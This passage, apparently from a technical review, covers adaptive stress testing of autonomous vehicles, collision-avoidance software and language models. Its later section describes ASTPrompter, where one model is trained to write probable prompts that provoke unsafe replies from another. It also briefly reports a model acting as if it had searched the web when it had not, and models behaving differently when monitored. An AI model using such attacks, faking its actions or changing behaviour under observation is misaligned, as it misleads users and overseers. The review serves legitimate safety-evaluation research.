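Drozdowski and Michalski also found that compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the instruction, which suggests that many pilots respond late. At 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot who starts after 12 seconds instead of 5 is 175 feet short of the software's predicted altitude, which is more than the 100-foot vertical limit for an NMAC. A tester could let the search vary the delay, but would need to know how often each delay occurs. The US recordings are too coarse to show this because most of the radars update only every 4.6 seconds.

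Better data on TCAS would not show how often pilots obey ACAS X. Katz and colleagues note that unnecessary alerts can make pilots trust a system less. ACAS X alerts less often than TCAS, so pilots may come to obey it more. Nobody could measure that before ACAS X entered service.

The ACAS X tests also assumed that the sensors made no errors. Real aircraft estimate each other's direction from radio signals, and Katz and colleagues say the errors in these estimates are correlated over time. Adding independent noise at each second would therefore make the simulator look more realistic but still penalise a persistent error far too heavily.

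### Pedestrians and traffic

The disturbance model in the crosswalk experiments was not based on field data. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* set the variance of a pedestrian's acceleration along the crossing to 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres per second squared, and drew a new acceleration at every step. Under this model, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second who notices the car and stops within one second would need ten steps in a row at 4.4 standard deviations. The density of this path is about $3 \times 10^{-43}$ times that of continuing at the same speed.

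People routinely stop for cars, so this figure can't be right. Most of the error comes from treating the ten steps as independent. If the pedestrian chose one acceleration and kept it for the whole second, the relative density would be about 1 in 18,000, which is still too low but far more plausible. With independent steps, the result also depends on the simulator's time step. Halving the time step without changing the variance would double the number of unlikely choices and so square the ratio, even though the pedestrian's motion would be the same.

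Nobody measured the variance of the pedestrian's acceleration or of the sensor noise, yet their ratio helps determine whether the search finds a failure caused by the pedestrian or by sensor errors. If a tester halves the variance of the noise, the correct penalty for every sensor error doubles, and a failure caused by the pedestrian may become the most likely one.

Traffic researchers have models with a firmer basis, because they fit them to naturalistic driving data, which instrumented vehicles or roadside sensors record as people drive normally. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) compared one such model with SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. A simple self-driving program made five million short trips in each, a total of about 1.2 million miles. It had 276 accidents in the fitted traffic and none in SUMO,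 whose designers built it to avoid accidents.

An AST search in SUMO's traffic could therefore be badly misleading about which accidents are likely. But the 276 accidents alone are not evidence that the fitted model is right. They amount to one every 4,500 miles, far more than human drivers have, and we can't tell from the total whether the self-driving program was poor or the simulated drivers were too reckless.

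Fitting a model to data also doesn't remove all the hand-set parts. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) takes its driving behaviour from two large datasets collected in Michigan, but it draws one of the starting gaps between vehicles uniformly from 20 to 100 metres. The vehicles also choose their actions independently every tenth of a second. A cut-in takes a single step, whereas a real lane change takes several seconds and gives the driver behind some warning.

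Even a model that closely matches ordinary driving may get crashes wrong, because the data contain so few of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, try to fix this by adding human error. They start from research on crash causes, which attributes about 41 percent of crashes to recognition failures, 33 percent to bad decisions, 11 percent to poor execution and 7 percent to sleep. In their simulator, each driver has a small chance at every step of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and other conflicts.

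An attention lapse is a promising kind of disturbance for AST. It lasts for some time, as real inattention does, and the reward function would penalize it once instead of at every step. Engineers would also find it easier to interpret than a sequence of odd accelerations.

Liu and colleagues then adjust how often each error occurs until the simulated crashes match real statistics. They predict the rate of crash type $k$ as

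$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

where $A_{k,i}$ is how much error $i$ contributes to crashes of that type, and $I_i$ is the factor by which they scale the error up or down. They choose the factors that bring the predictions closest to the real rates, keeping each factor between 0.5 and 2, then rerun the simulator and repeat. This part of their study sets out the method and doesn't give the resulting crash rates.

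Matching the crash statistics doesn't guarantee that the model has the right causes. Suppose that inattention produces 6 rear-end crashes per million trips in the simulator, misjudged speed produces 4, and the real total is 10. The model would fit equally well if inattention produced 3 and misjudged speed produced 7. A search could return a crash caused by inattention in the first version and one caused by misjudged speed in the second. Data on other crash types may help show which version is right, but only if the two errors contribute to those crashes in different proportions.

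A good fit also doesn't validate the model, because the method forces the simulated crash types towards the real ones. Modellers could test the model by leaving one crash type out of the calibration and predicting it, or by calibrating on one city and predicting crashes in another. Liu and colleagues describe their estimate of a self-driving car's crash rate as unbiased. That should be true within the simulator, but any errors in the simulated drivers would carry over to the estimate for real roads.

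Another weak point is how the disturbance model represents other drivers' reactions to the tested car. In the simpler of Liu and colleagues' two tests, a vehicle that cuts in keeps a constant speed whatever the tested car does, which makes the test easier to repeat on a track. Real drivers might slow down or abandon the manoeuvre. The naturalistic data mostly show people reacting to other human drivers. People may treat a cautious self-driving car differently, for example by cutting in more often because they expect it to brake.

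### Searching under several plausible models

Testers will rarely have enough data to settle on one disturbance model, but they can check whether the choice matters. The easiest way is to take the failures a search has already found and recalculate their densities under several models that fit the data about equally well. This usually requires no new simulation, but it does require a record of the disturbances themselves, because a new model will turn saved random seeds into different disturbances.

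In the example with ten disturbances, the isolated spike ranks first if errors are independent, and the steady drift ranks first if they are correlated. The tester would then measure the correlation, which would probably cost much less than redesigning the system to withstand a failure that may never happen. If engineers can't measure it, they could work on both failures. Failures that stay near the top under every plausible model deserve attention first.

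Rescoring can't reveal failures that the original search never found. In the ACAS X tests, it couldn't reveal an NMAC with a disobedient pilot, because every path assumed that pilots obeyed. The tester has to run the search again under each model, and the models have to make different assumptions, with one including pilots who respond late, another correlated sensor errors, and a third heavier tails. Refitting the same model to different months of radar data would show how much the results depend on chance, but every version would still use the same smoothing and spread climbs evenly across the top range.

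## Repeating simulated failures elsewhere: better simulators, physical tests and incident records

Even a carefully measured disturbance model can't show that a simulated failure would happen to a real vehicle, because the simulator may model the physics, sensors or timing incorrectly. Testers can find out only by looking for the same failure elsewhere, such as in a more detailed simulator, on a test track or in incident records. Failures found by AST have also occurred in more detailed simulators, but there seems to be almost no published evidence from test tracks or incident records.

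### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A simulator that models the sensors and runs the full driving software is often too slow for the thousands of runs that reinforcement learning needs. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer first search for a failure in a faster, less detailed simulator, then use the backward algorithm to look for a similar one in the detailed simulator. The algorithm works back from the end of the first failure and varies the disturbances at random, so it can find a collision even if the original disturbances no longer cause one.

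Four case studies use the crosswalk scenario. In three of them, the simpler simulator takes longer time steps (0.5 seconds instead of 0.1), rounds every quantity to one decimal place, or omits the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian. In the fourth, the detailed simulator adds a perception system that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

| Difference between the simulators | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, starting from the cheap failure | Detailed steps, searching directly | Saving in detailed steps |
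|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 | 66% |
| Rounding | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 | 94% |
| Smoothing filter | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 | 94% |
| Lidar perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 | 95% |

In the first three rows, the algorithm also reused the neural network from the low-fidelity search. When it started with an untrained network instead, the savings were 56, 72 and 58 percent.

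The savings leave out steps run in the simpler simulator. If every step took the same time, the method would have taken longer than a direct search in the rounding and filter studies. In the filter study, it saves time only if a simple step takes less than about 38 percent as long as a detailed one. This condition is usually easy to meet. In the ferry study, the simple simulator ran about 450 times as fast as the detailed one.

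The last study used DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in a low-fidelity simulator, the algorithm found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. The study did not run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison, but at that speed 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The car still used the simple car-following program from the other studies, so the result shows that AST can run on an industrial simulator but does not show that it can find failures in industrial driving software.

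The program rejects a failure from the low-fidelity simulator as false if it moves its starting point back five times in a row without finding a collision. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer don't report how many failures it rejected, and all of their published case studies ended in a collision, so the share of failures that recur in the high-fidelity simulator is unknown. They mention several cases in which the reused network found no collision and an untrained one did. The program can therefore reject a failure because its search missed a collision, and a tester who relied on the rule could discard real failures.

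The method can also miss failures that exist only in the detailed simulator, because it searches near failures found in the less detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer accept this bias because they want to find one likely and instructive failure. They warn that it could be a critical flaw if the goal were to estimate the total probability of failure.

In each study, the failures scored slightly or clearly better on likelihood than those from the direct search, but they may still have been very unlikely. The best score in the time-step study was −745.6 over at most 50 steps, or about 15 points per step. If the program used the AST Toolbox's usual penalty, the Mahalanobis distance, that is more than six times the average for random disturbances. The study measured how quickly each search found a collision, so the searches may not have had time to make their collisions more likely.

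### When two simulators share a mistake

A failure that recurs in a second simulator may still be false, because both simulators can contain the same error. In the crosswalk studies, both simulators used a pedestrian who ignores the car. A collision in which the pedestrian walks into a stopped car would recur, even if real people rarely do this.

Suppose half the failures found in a simple simulator are real, and a detailed simulator reproduces all of the real ones. If it also reproduces a fifth of the false ones, 83 percent of the reproduced failures are real. If it shares most of the simple simulator's errors and reproduces nine tenths of the false ones, only 53 percent are real, barely more than the original half. The tester can't tell which case applies without measuring the real system. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish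 agreement with physical outcomes.

Physical measurements can reveal errors that are hard to notice in simulation. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulator with a real vehicle on manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The simulator gave between 3.5 and 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real peak roll. These results are inconsistent, because more sideways acceleration produces more roll in a real vehicle. An AST search for rollovers in this simulator might find none, even if the real vehicle rolled over easily.

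### False failures

Some simulated failures come from the simulator rather than the system under test. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,219 events from simulated traffic as 230 valid failures of the driving system, 299 valid dangerous events and 690 artifacts caused by the simulator. One such artifact is a car making an emergency stop because the simulated map has a break in the road.

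Artifacts therefore made up 57 percent of the pool, but that is not the share of simulated crashes that are false. The pool contains 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking. There were also 230 valid failures, so Cui and colleagues probably counted every collision as valid and only cases of hard braking as artifacts. The events also came from ordinary simulator logs, so the figure can't be used to estimate AST's artifact rate.

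The labels are also uncertain. The researchers checked a sample of 141 failures from their studies themselves, and their labels exactly matched the original ones in only 41 percent of cases. The differences were mainly about which failures were duplicates, and the labels matched for all the artifacts.

How testers choose events can greatly affect how many artifacts they get. When Cui and colleagues chose 100 events for variety alone, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artifacts. When they chose the 100 events with the highest risk scores, they got 100 valid failures and no artifacts. But in a second pool, which they built to include dangerous-looking artifacts, choosing by risk yielded 25 artifacts. Rewarding variety led to new failure mechanisms in the crosswalk tests, but it could also lead to artifacts, so testers who use such a reward should check for them.

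AST's likelihood term can't remove simulator artifacts that need no unusual disturbances. If a break in the simulator's map makes a car stop suddenly, another car can hit it even in calm weather with perfect sensors. That path would have a very high likelihood and could outrank every real failure. Engineers would probably notice a fault this crude, but they might not notice a small error in how the simulated brakes respond.

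### Replaying failures on a track

None of the AST results described so far comes from physical hardware, and there may be no published case of an AST failure reproduced on a real vehicle, vessel or aircraft. The evidence from physical tests comes from other kinds of simulation-based testing.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a real car that ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set out, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They drew these values uniformly from fixed ranges, so unlike AST, their search did not favour more likely values. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5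 metres of each other, which happened in 2 percent of the simulations.

They then took seven versions to a test track in California, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Safe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 versions) | 1 | 14 |

The simulation was clearly a useful guide. If all 23 runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But several runs repeat the same version, so they aren't fully independent, and two unsafe versions are too few to give a reliable recurrence rate. The only surprise was in a version that Fremont and colleagues had chosen as marginal, where the car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

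A single replay could easily have misled the testers. One of the unsafe versions was unsafe in two of its four track runs, and the other in three of four. If a failure recurs 60 percent of the time, a tester has a 40 percent chance of missing it with one replay and about a 6 percent chance with three.

The causes of the failures also varied. In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, the same version kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. A failure can therefore recur on the track for a different reason than in simulation, so engineers can't confirm the simulated cause just by counting collisions. Fremont and colleagues list causes for the track runs but not for the simulated ones.

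Track equipment limits which failures testers can replay. Fremont and colleagues left out some unsafe versions of their scenario in which the pedestrian set out late, because these were harder to reproduce. An operator also had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, which could introduce timing errors. Even without such errors, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully capture a slight uphill slope.

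Testers may also replay a milder version of a failure for safety, or start it partway through to save space. Neither can reliably replace the full failure. Li and colleagues tested eight open driving programs and found that most behaved inconsistently. Such a program may pass a hard test but fail an easier one, or pass a manoeuvre from the beginning but fail when it starts partway through.

### Hundreds of tests on a small car

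*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) reports far more physical tests, run with a car one sixteenth of full size. Three neural networks each steered the car round a track and a simulated car round a copy of that track. The researchers didn't use AST either, but altered the camera images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes in brightness, or with adversarial patterns, which an attacker computes to make a network steer wrongly.

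| Type of test | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruptions (285 tests) | 165 | 44 | 76 |
| Adversarial patterns (36 tests) | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Under ordinary corruptions, 197 simulated tests and 206 physical ones ended in some kind of failure. Comparing only these totals would make the simulator look more accurate than it was, because 25 of the 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation ended in failure on the physical track. Simulation was especially misleading for changes in brightness, which caused failures in 27 of 45 simulated tests and 38 of 45 physical ones.

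The adversarial tests may be more relevant to AST, although there were only 36. Whenever the simulated and physical results disagreed, the simulation had produced a false alarm or at least exaggerated the severity. Stocco and colleagues suggest that simulated images are easier to attack because they are clean and predictable. AST also searches for whatever makes the simulated system fail, so it may exploit features that the real world lacks. If so, AST failures would recur in the real world less often than failures from random simulation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

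Stocco and colleagues also found an easy way to choose which passes to check, by measuring how uncertain each network was during the simulated run. Replaying only the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures.

Full-size tests on this scale are rare. In the second part of their study, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, another open-source driving program, mainly in simulated traffic. They estimated about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. They also found that Autoware failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it, and that fix is better evidence of a genuine defect than reproducing the failure in another simulator would be.

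Liu and colleagues also took an Autoware car and a Tesla to a physical track, but only to show that their tests were feasible there. The Tesla passed both manoeuvres they tried. Its result doesn't help confirm Autoware's simulated failures, since the Tesla runs different software.

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 report how often the system passed, failed or disengaged. Most of the others compare images, trajectories or speeds. A simulator can match these closely and still give the wrong result for a car that needs to brake at the last moment.

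### Crash reports

Incident records are in one way the best evidence about real-world risk, because no tester chose the disturbances. Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report many of their crashes to regulators. In a common type of reported crash, another driver runs into a self-driving car that has stopped or slowed down.

In AST's best-known crosswalk failures, the car is also stopped or slow when it is hit, but it is a pedestrian who runs into it. The resemblance is weaker still in the experiment that put a second car behind the first. With the standard reward, the search returned only failures that a pedestrian had caused. Failures in which the second car followed too closely appeared only when the search rewarded variety. Cars on real roads are surely hit from behind far more often than pedestrians walk into stopped cars, so the search probably ranked these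 two kinds of failure in the wrong order, likely because pedestrians ignore cars in its disturbance model.

This is only a loose comparison, because the experiment covered one crosswalk and the reports cover whole cities. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) makes a closer comparison by examining the seconds before impact in crashes generated by a program called CrashSim. In real crashes, vehicles tend to brake harder as the collision approaches. CrashSim reproduces this, whereas vehicles from two other generators mostly keep accelerating. CrashSim also matches where vehicles hit each other in real crashes, although this is less impressive because the program draws on real crash data.

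AST researchers could run the same check on their own failures. In one simulated crosswalk failure, for example, the pedestrian almost stops and then turns hard into the car. Video from crashes and near misses could show whether real pedestrians do this. Public crash reports usually contain much less about the car's sensor errors, so checking a failure caused by sensor noise would probably require the company's own logs.

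### Collision avoidance in service

For aircraft, the obvious comparison is with ACAS X's record in airline service. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes, so their results don't include such a record, and it may take a long time to accumulate enough incidents for a comparison.

The radar data behind the encounter model contained about one encounter per 58 flight hours. In random simulations with a later ACAS X prototype, about one encounter in 5,700 ended in an NMAC. If every aircraft carried ACAS X and these rates held in service, there would be one NMAC about every 330,000 flight hours. If only a tenth of aircraft carried it and aircraft met at random, one encounter in a hundred would involve two equipped aircraft. Another 24 million flight hours of radar data would then include about 4,100 such encounters, of which, on average, fewer than one would end in an NMAC.

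Investigators could look for the earlier steps of a failure instead. In the most important ACAS X failure that AST found, three aircraft all received contradictory coordination messages. Recorded messages could show how often such contradictions occur, even if the aircraft never come close to each other. But the developers were already working on the problem when AST found it, so the version in service may no longer behave this way.

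### What confounds the comparison

If engineers fix a failure that AST found and it never happens in service, the record looks the same as if the failure had been a false alarm. Software updates made for other reasons can have the same effect. Researchers therefore need to know which software version was running in each incident and what had changed since the AST search.

Rare failures may also be missing from a fleet's record by chance. If a failure happens on average once in 50 million miles, a fleet that drives 20 million miles has a 67 percent chance of never experiencing it. The absence of the failure from that fleet's record would be strong evidence against a predicted rate of once in a million miles, but AST doesn't predict rates per mile.

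Raw counts also depend on exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets each kind of situation. Suppose a fleet reports 40 crashes in which another driver hit one of its vehicles from behind and 4 in which one of its vehicles hit a pedestrian. If the fleet's vehicles had a car close behind them 400,000 times and met a crossing pedestrian 4,000 times, a pedestrian crash was ten times as likely per encounter. A crosswalk search starts with a pedestrian already in the scene, so the rate per encounter is the right comparison for its results, although an insurer would care more about the total number of crashes.

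Some incidents involve things the simulator leaves out, such as a flat tyre, a police officer directing traffic or a passenger who opens a door. AST can't find these incidents, however good its search is. They should count against any claim that AST's failures represent all the risk on the road, but not against the claim that it finds the most likely failure in its simulator. Researchers who discard them before comparing the two sets of failures would make AST look more representative than it is.

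### A test of AST's predictions

A fair test would record AST's predictions before anyone knows the results. Researchers would freeze one version of the driving software, the simulator and the disturbance model, then collect four groups of cases:

- failures from AST
- failures from the same search without the likelihood term
- failures from random simulation
- runs that the software passed in simulation

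For each failure, the project team would write down the mechanism and what would count as a recurrence, then give the list to someone outside the project. Track staff would replay each case at least three times, in random order, without knowing which group it came from. Independent reviewers would decide from the logs whether the same mechanism had recurred. The results should include all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and on the track, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend.

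If AST failures recur 60 percent of the time and failures from another group recur 30 percent of the time, about 40 cases per group would give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Four groups of 40 cases, with three runs per case, make 480 runs. Fremont and colleagues spent half a day setting up and did about 25 runs in the other half, with a crew of about eight. At that pace, 480 runs would take around 20 days, and longer if the cases needed different layouts. A pilot study on a small car like the one Stocco and colleagues used would take about 40 hours at five minutes per run. Its results might not hold for a full-size car, but it would show whether the procedure works.

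Track staff can't make a real sensor produce a chosen error on demand, but they could add the simulated errors to the sensor's real readings before the driving software receives them. This would test whether the software fails on those readings, but not whether real sensors ever produce them.

Track tests can show that a failure is possible, but researchers need field data to learn whether it is common. AST ranks single paths, so they would first have to sample around each path to estimate the total probability of failures that share its mechanism. They could then publish a forecast, for example that late braking will cause 60 percent of the fleet's near misses at crosswalks over the next year. The fleet would log every near miss and every pedestrian crossing, and reviewers who hadn't seen the forecast would sort the near misses by cause. If 18 of 30 near misses involved late braking, the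 true share would probably be between about 40 and 77 percent. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that next year's near misses will have the same causes as last year's.

A company can't leave a dangerous defect in its cars for the sake of an experiment. It could fix the defect, keep a copy of the old software, and run new road recordings through that copy to see whether it would have braked late. This works only until the old software would have acted differently from the software driving the car, because a recording can't show how other road users would have responded. After that point, the researchers would need a simulator again.

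The two stages together would help engineers locate the problem when a prediction fails. If a failure doesn't recur on the track, the likely cause is the simulator's physics or sensors. If it recurs reliably on the track but rarely happens in the field, the disturbance model probably overestimates its probability.

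## Language models: testing with likely prompts

Some researchers now use AST on language models. The disturbance is a prompt, or text added to one, and a failure is an unsafe output. Testers seem not to need to fit a disturbance model to field data, because they can calculate how probable a prompt is from the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to every possible next word.

The usual measure is perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model assigns token $w_i$ a probability $p(w_i)$ given all the text before it, the perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

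$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as guessing which of 20 equally likely tokens comes next. Probable text has low perplexity.

### ASTPrompter

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to attack another. The tested models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests, so they continued whatever text they received. Each test starts with a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacking model adds text, the tested model continues it, and the two alternate for three turns.

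The reward for the attacker is

$$R = \alpha\,U(\text{reply}) + \zeta\,U(\text{attack and reply}) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(\text{attack})}{\text{length of attack}}$$

$U$ is Llama Guard 3's score, from 0 to 1, for how unsafe the text is; Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier. The second term covers texts that are harmless separately but unsafe together. The third, the likelihood term, is the negative logarithm of the attack's perplexity under the tested model. The attacker writes two candidate texts at each turn, and training makes it favour the one with the higher reward.

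Hardy and colleagues compared this attacker with four other sources of prompts. The tested model in each case was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024:

| Source of prompts | Replies rated unsafe | Average log perplexity | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without further training | 2.6% | 3.07 | 21 |
| Llama trained on text that tends to provoke toxic replies | 7.4% | 3.53 | 34 |
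| AdvPrompter, retrained on its own successful attacks | 5.7% | 4.42 | 83 |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 3.0% | 4.28 | 72 |
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 | 39 |

ASTPrompter was clearly the most effective attacker. Hardy and colleagues summarise the result by combining two figures from different comparisons. ASTPrompter's success rate was about five times that of the Llama trained on provocative text, whose prompts were slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. Compared with AdvPrompter's prompts, ASTPrompter's were 2.1 times as likely per token.

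Small differences in probability per token multiply over the length of a prompt. A factor of 2.1 per token makes a 20-token prompt about 3 million times as probable. Hardy and colleagues say their attack barely changes perplexity compared with untrained Llama, but over 20 tokens that difference would make a prompt about 160,000 times less probable.

Dividing by length also makes ASTPrompter favour text that is probable for its length, rather than the most likely failure, which is what AST searches for. Suppose one attack has 10 tokens and a log perplexity of 3.5, and another has 20 tokens and a log perplexity of 3. The reward ranks the longer attack as more likely, although the shorter one is about 70 billion times as probable.

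The main comparison used only one random seed. In a later set of tests, Llama attacking Llama produced an average unsafety score of 0.227 instead of 0.425, so the results may depend heavily on the training run or settings.

### Removing the likelihood term

The crosswalk experiments compared search algorithms but did not include a comparison of the same algorithm with and without the likelihood term. Hardy and colleagues came closer by varying the term's weight, $\gamma$, from 0 to 1. At low values, the attacks succeeded more often but had higher perplexity. The term therefore makes prompts more probable but less successful, as one would expect from adding it to the reward.

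It is less clear whether the likelihood term changes which failures the search finds. The attackers usually steered the conversation towards politics, sexual content or profanity, and Hardy and colleagues saw no clear trend in these strategies when they varied the reward's weights. The term may have changed the wording of the attacks more than the kinds of failure they exposed.

The results may also reveal more about the attackers than about the tested models. Hardy and colleagues trained four attackers, each from a different model, and ran each against all four models:

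| Attacker trained from | Average unsafety score across the four tested models |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| TinyLlama | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The scores depended heavily on the attacker and very little on the model being tested. A model that only continues text tends to match the tone of what came before, so almost any such model will give a nasty reply to a nasty attack. A developer could hardly use these scores to decide which model is safer.

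The attacks may still be useful for training. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-2, an older model, training against such attacks roughly halved the average unsafety score of its replies. None of this shows how the method would perform on today's assistants, whose developers train them to refuse harmful requests.

### A planner with missing sensors

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied AST to language models that choose a car's next action on a simulated highway. The prompt describes the traffic, and the search can hide a sensor reading, add noise, reorder the details, remove worked examples, or switch between cautious and aggressive instructions. These changes can produce 240 versions of each prompt.

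This version of AST has no likelihood term. Each step's reward is the change in a measure of undesirable behaviour, such as how much the model's answers vary or how badly its chosen actions turn out. The changes add up to the final value of that measure, so the search looks for the worst version of the prompt, however improbable. This kind of search is called falsification in work on older test methods.

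Chakraborty and colleagues treat all sensor failures alike but suggest that testers could penalise the less likely ones. The penalty would matter a lot because, if each sensor independently drops out once in a thousand moments, losing three particular sensors at once is a million times rarer than losing one. Testers could measure these rates from vehicle logs, so a likelihood term is easier to justify for sensor failures than for free text.

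The search may not have helped much. When Chakraborty and colleagues searched all the versions, the models gave more than two different answers in five tries on 45 percent of them. Two shorter searches, which covered about a quarter of the versions, found the same inconsistency in 45 and 43 percent of those they covered. A search that focused on the worst versions should have found a higher share, so picking versions at random might have done about as well on this measure.

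They also used the results to predict when a model would answer inconsistently in new driving situations. On a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, the predictions scored between 45 and 88, depending on the model and the search. These scores are mainly of historical interest because they come from small open models from 2024 and 2025.

### Probable to the model or common among users

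ASTPrompter uses the tested model as its own disturbance model. This is like using a car's predictions about pedestrians to simulate pedestrians when testing that car. If a developer trains the model not to write a certain kind of request, the model's perplexity for that request may rise, but users will send it just as often.

In Hardy and colleagues' comparison, human-written prompts had more than three times the perplexity of text from untrained Llama. This is partly because the sampling settings made the model favour its more probable words, and partly because the people were trying to provoke a chatbot. Even so, the model assigned low probability to text that people really wrote, so a search for low perplexity would tend to avoid such text.

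Wording causes a second problem. Suppose users can ask for the same harmful thing in a million ways, each with a probability of one in a trillion. Together, these wordings have a probability of one in a million. Another request has only one common wording, with a probability of one in a billion. AST would return the second request, although users make the first one a thousand times as often. Single paths can mislead in any AST problem, but language makes this worse because people can reword almost anything.

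To estimate how often a request occurs, testers would have to group prompts by meaning and add up their probabilities under a model of what users send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of that model can change the estimate greatly. The researchers looked for responses that were at least 20,000 tokens long or repeated almost endlessly. Their program uses a small language model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, which gives every prompt a definite probability.

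The program then estimates the failure probability in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. The program generated more prompts like the ones behind those responses, and a tenth of the new responses exceeded 1,719 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118, and about a third of the responses in the last round reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives

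$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. Random sampling with the same number would have found about one failure.

When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, the estimate for the same tested model sometimes changed almost 60-fold. They say that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. Developers can still use the figures to compare models on the same prompts, but an AST likelihood based on an equally arbitrary choice of model deserves the same caution.

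### Comparison with real conversations

There seems to be no published comparison between AST's prompts and what users send. The best evidence about the value of real traffic comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared those rates with the rates after release.

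OpenAI also has a set of challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold in the next model, these prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Ordinary conversations did so 92 percent of the time. Real prompts that have caused failures can therefore be a poor sample of the conversations in which failures happen.

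For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest forecasting error concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so these differences mattered more here than changes in what users asked.

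Outside researchers can't usually see a company's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic, which is accurate enough for a rough check on AST. Researchers could group AST's prompts by meaning and look for the same requests in 100,000 WildChat conversations. If a request didn't appear, it would probably be rarer than about 3 in 100,000 in that kind of traffic.

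Another advantage of real conversations is that they look less like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the runs from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. This matters because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Low-perplexity prompts might make a test harder to recognise, which would be a good reason to keep AST's likelihood term, but Hardy and colleagues didn't test this.

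### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Even a sample of a million real conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples.

They measure the probability $p$ that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest value grows with the number of queries, $n$. Their method assumes that for large $n$

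$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

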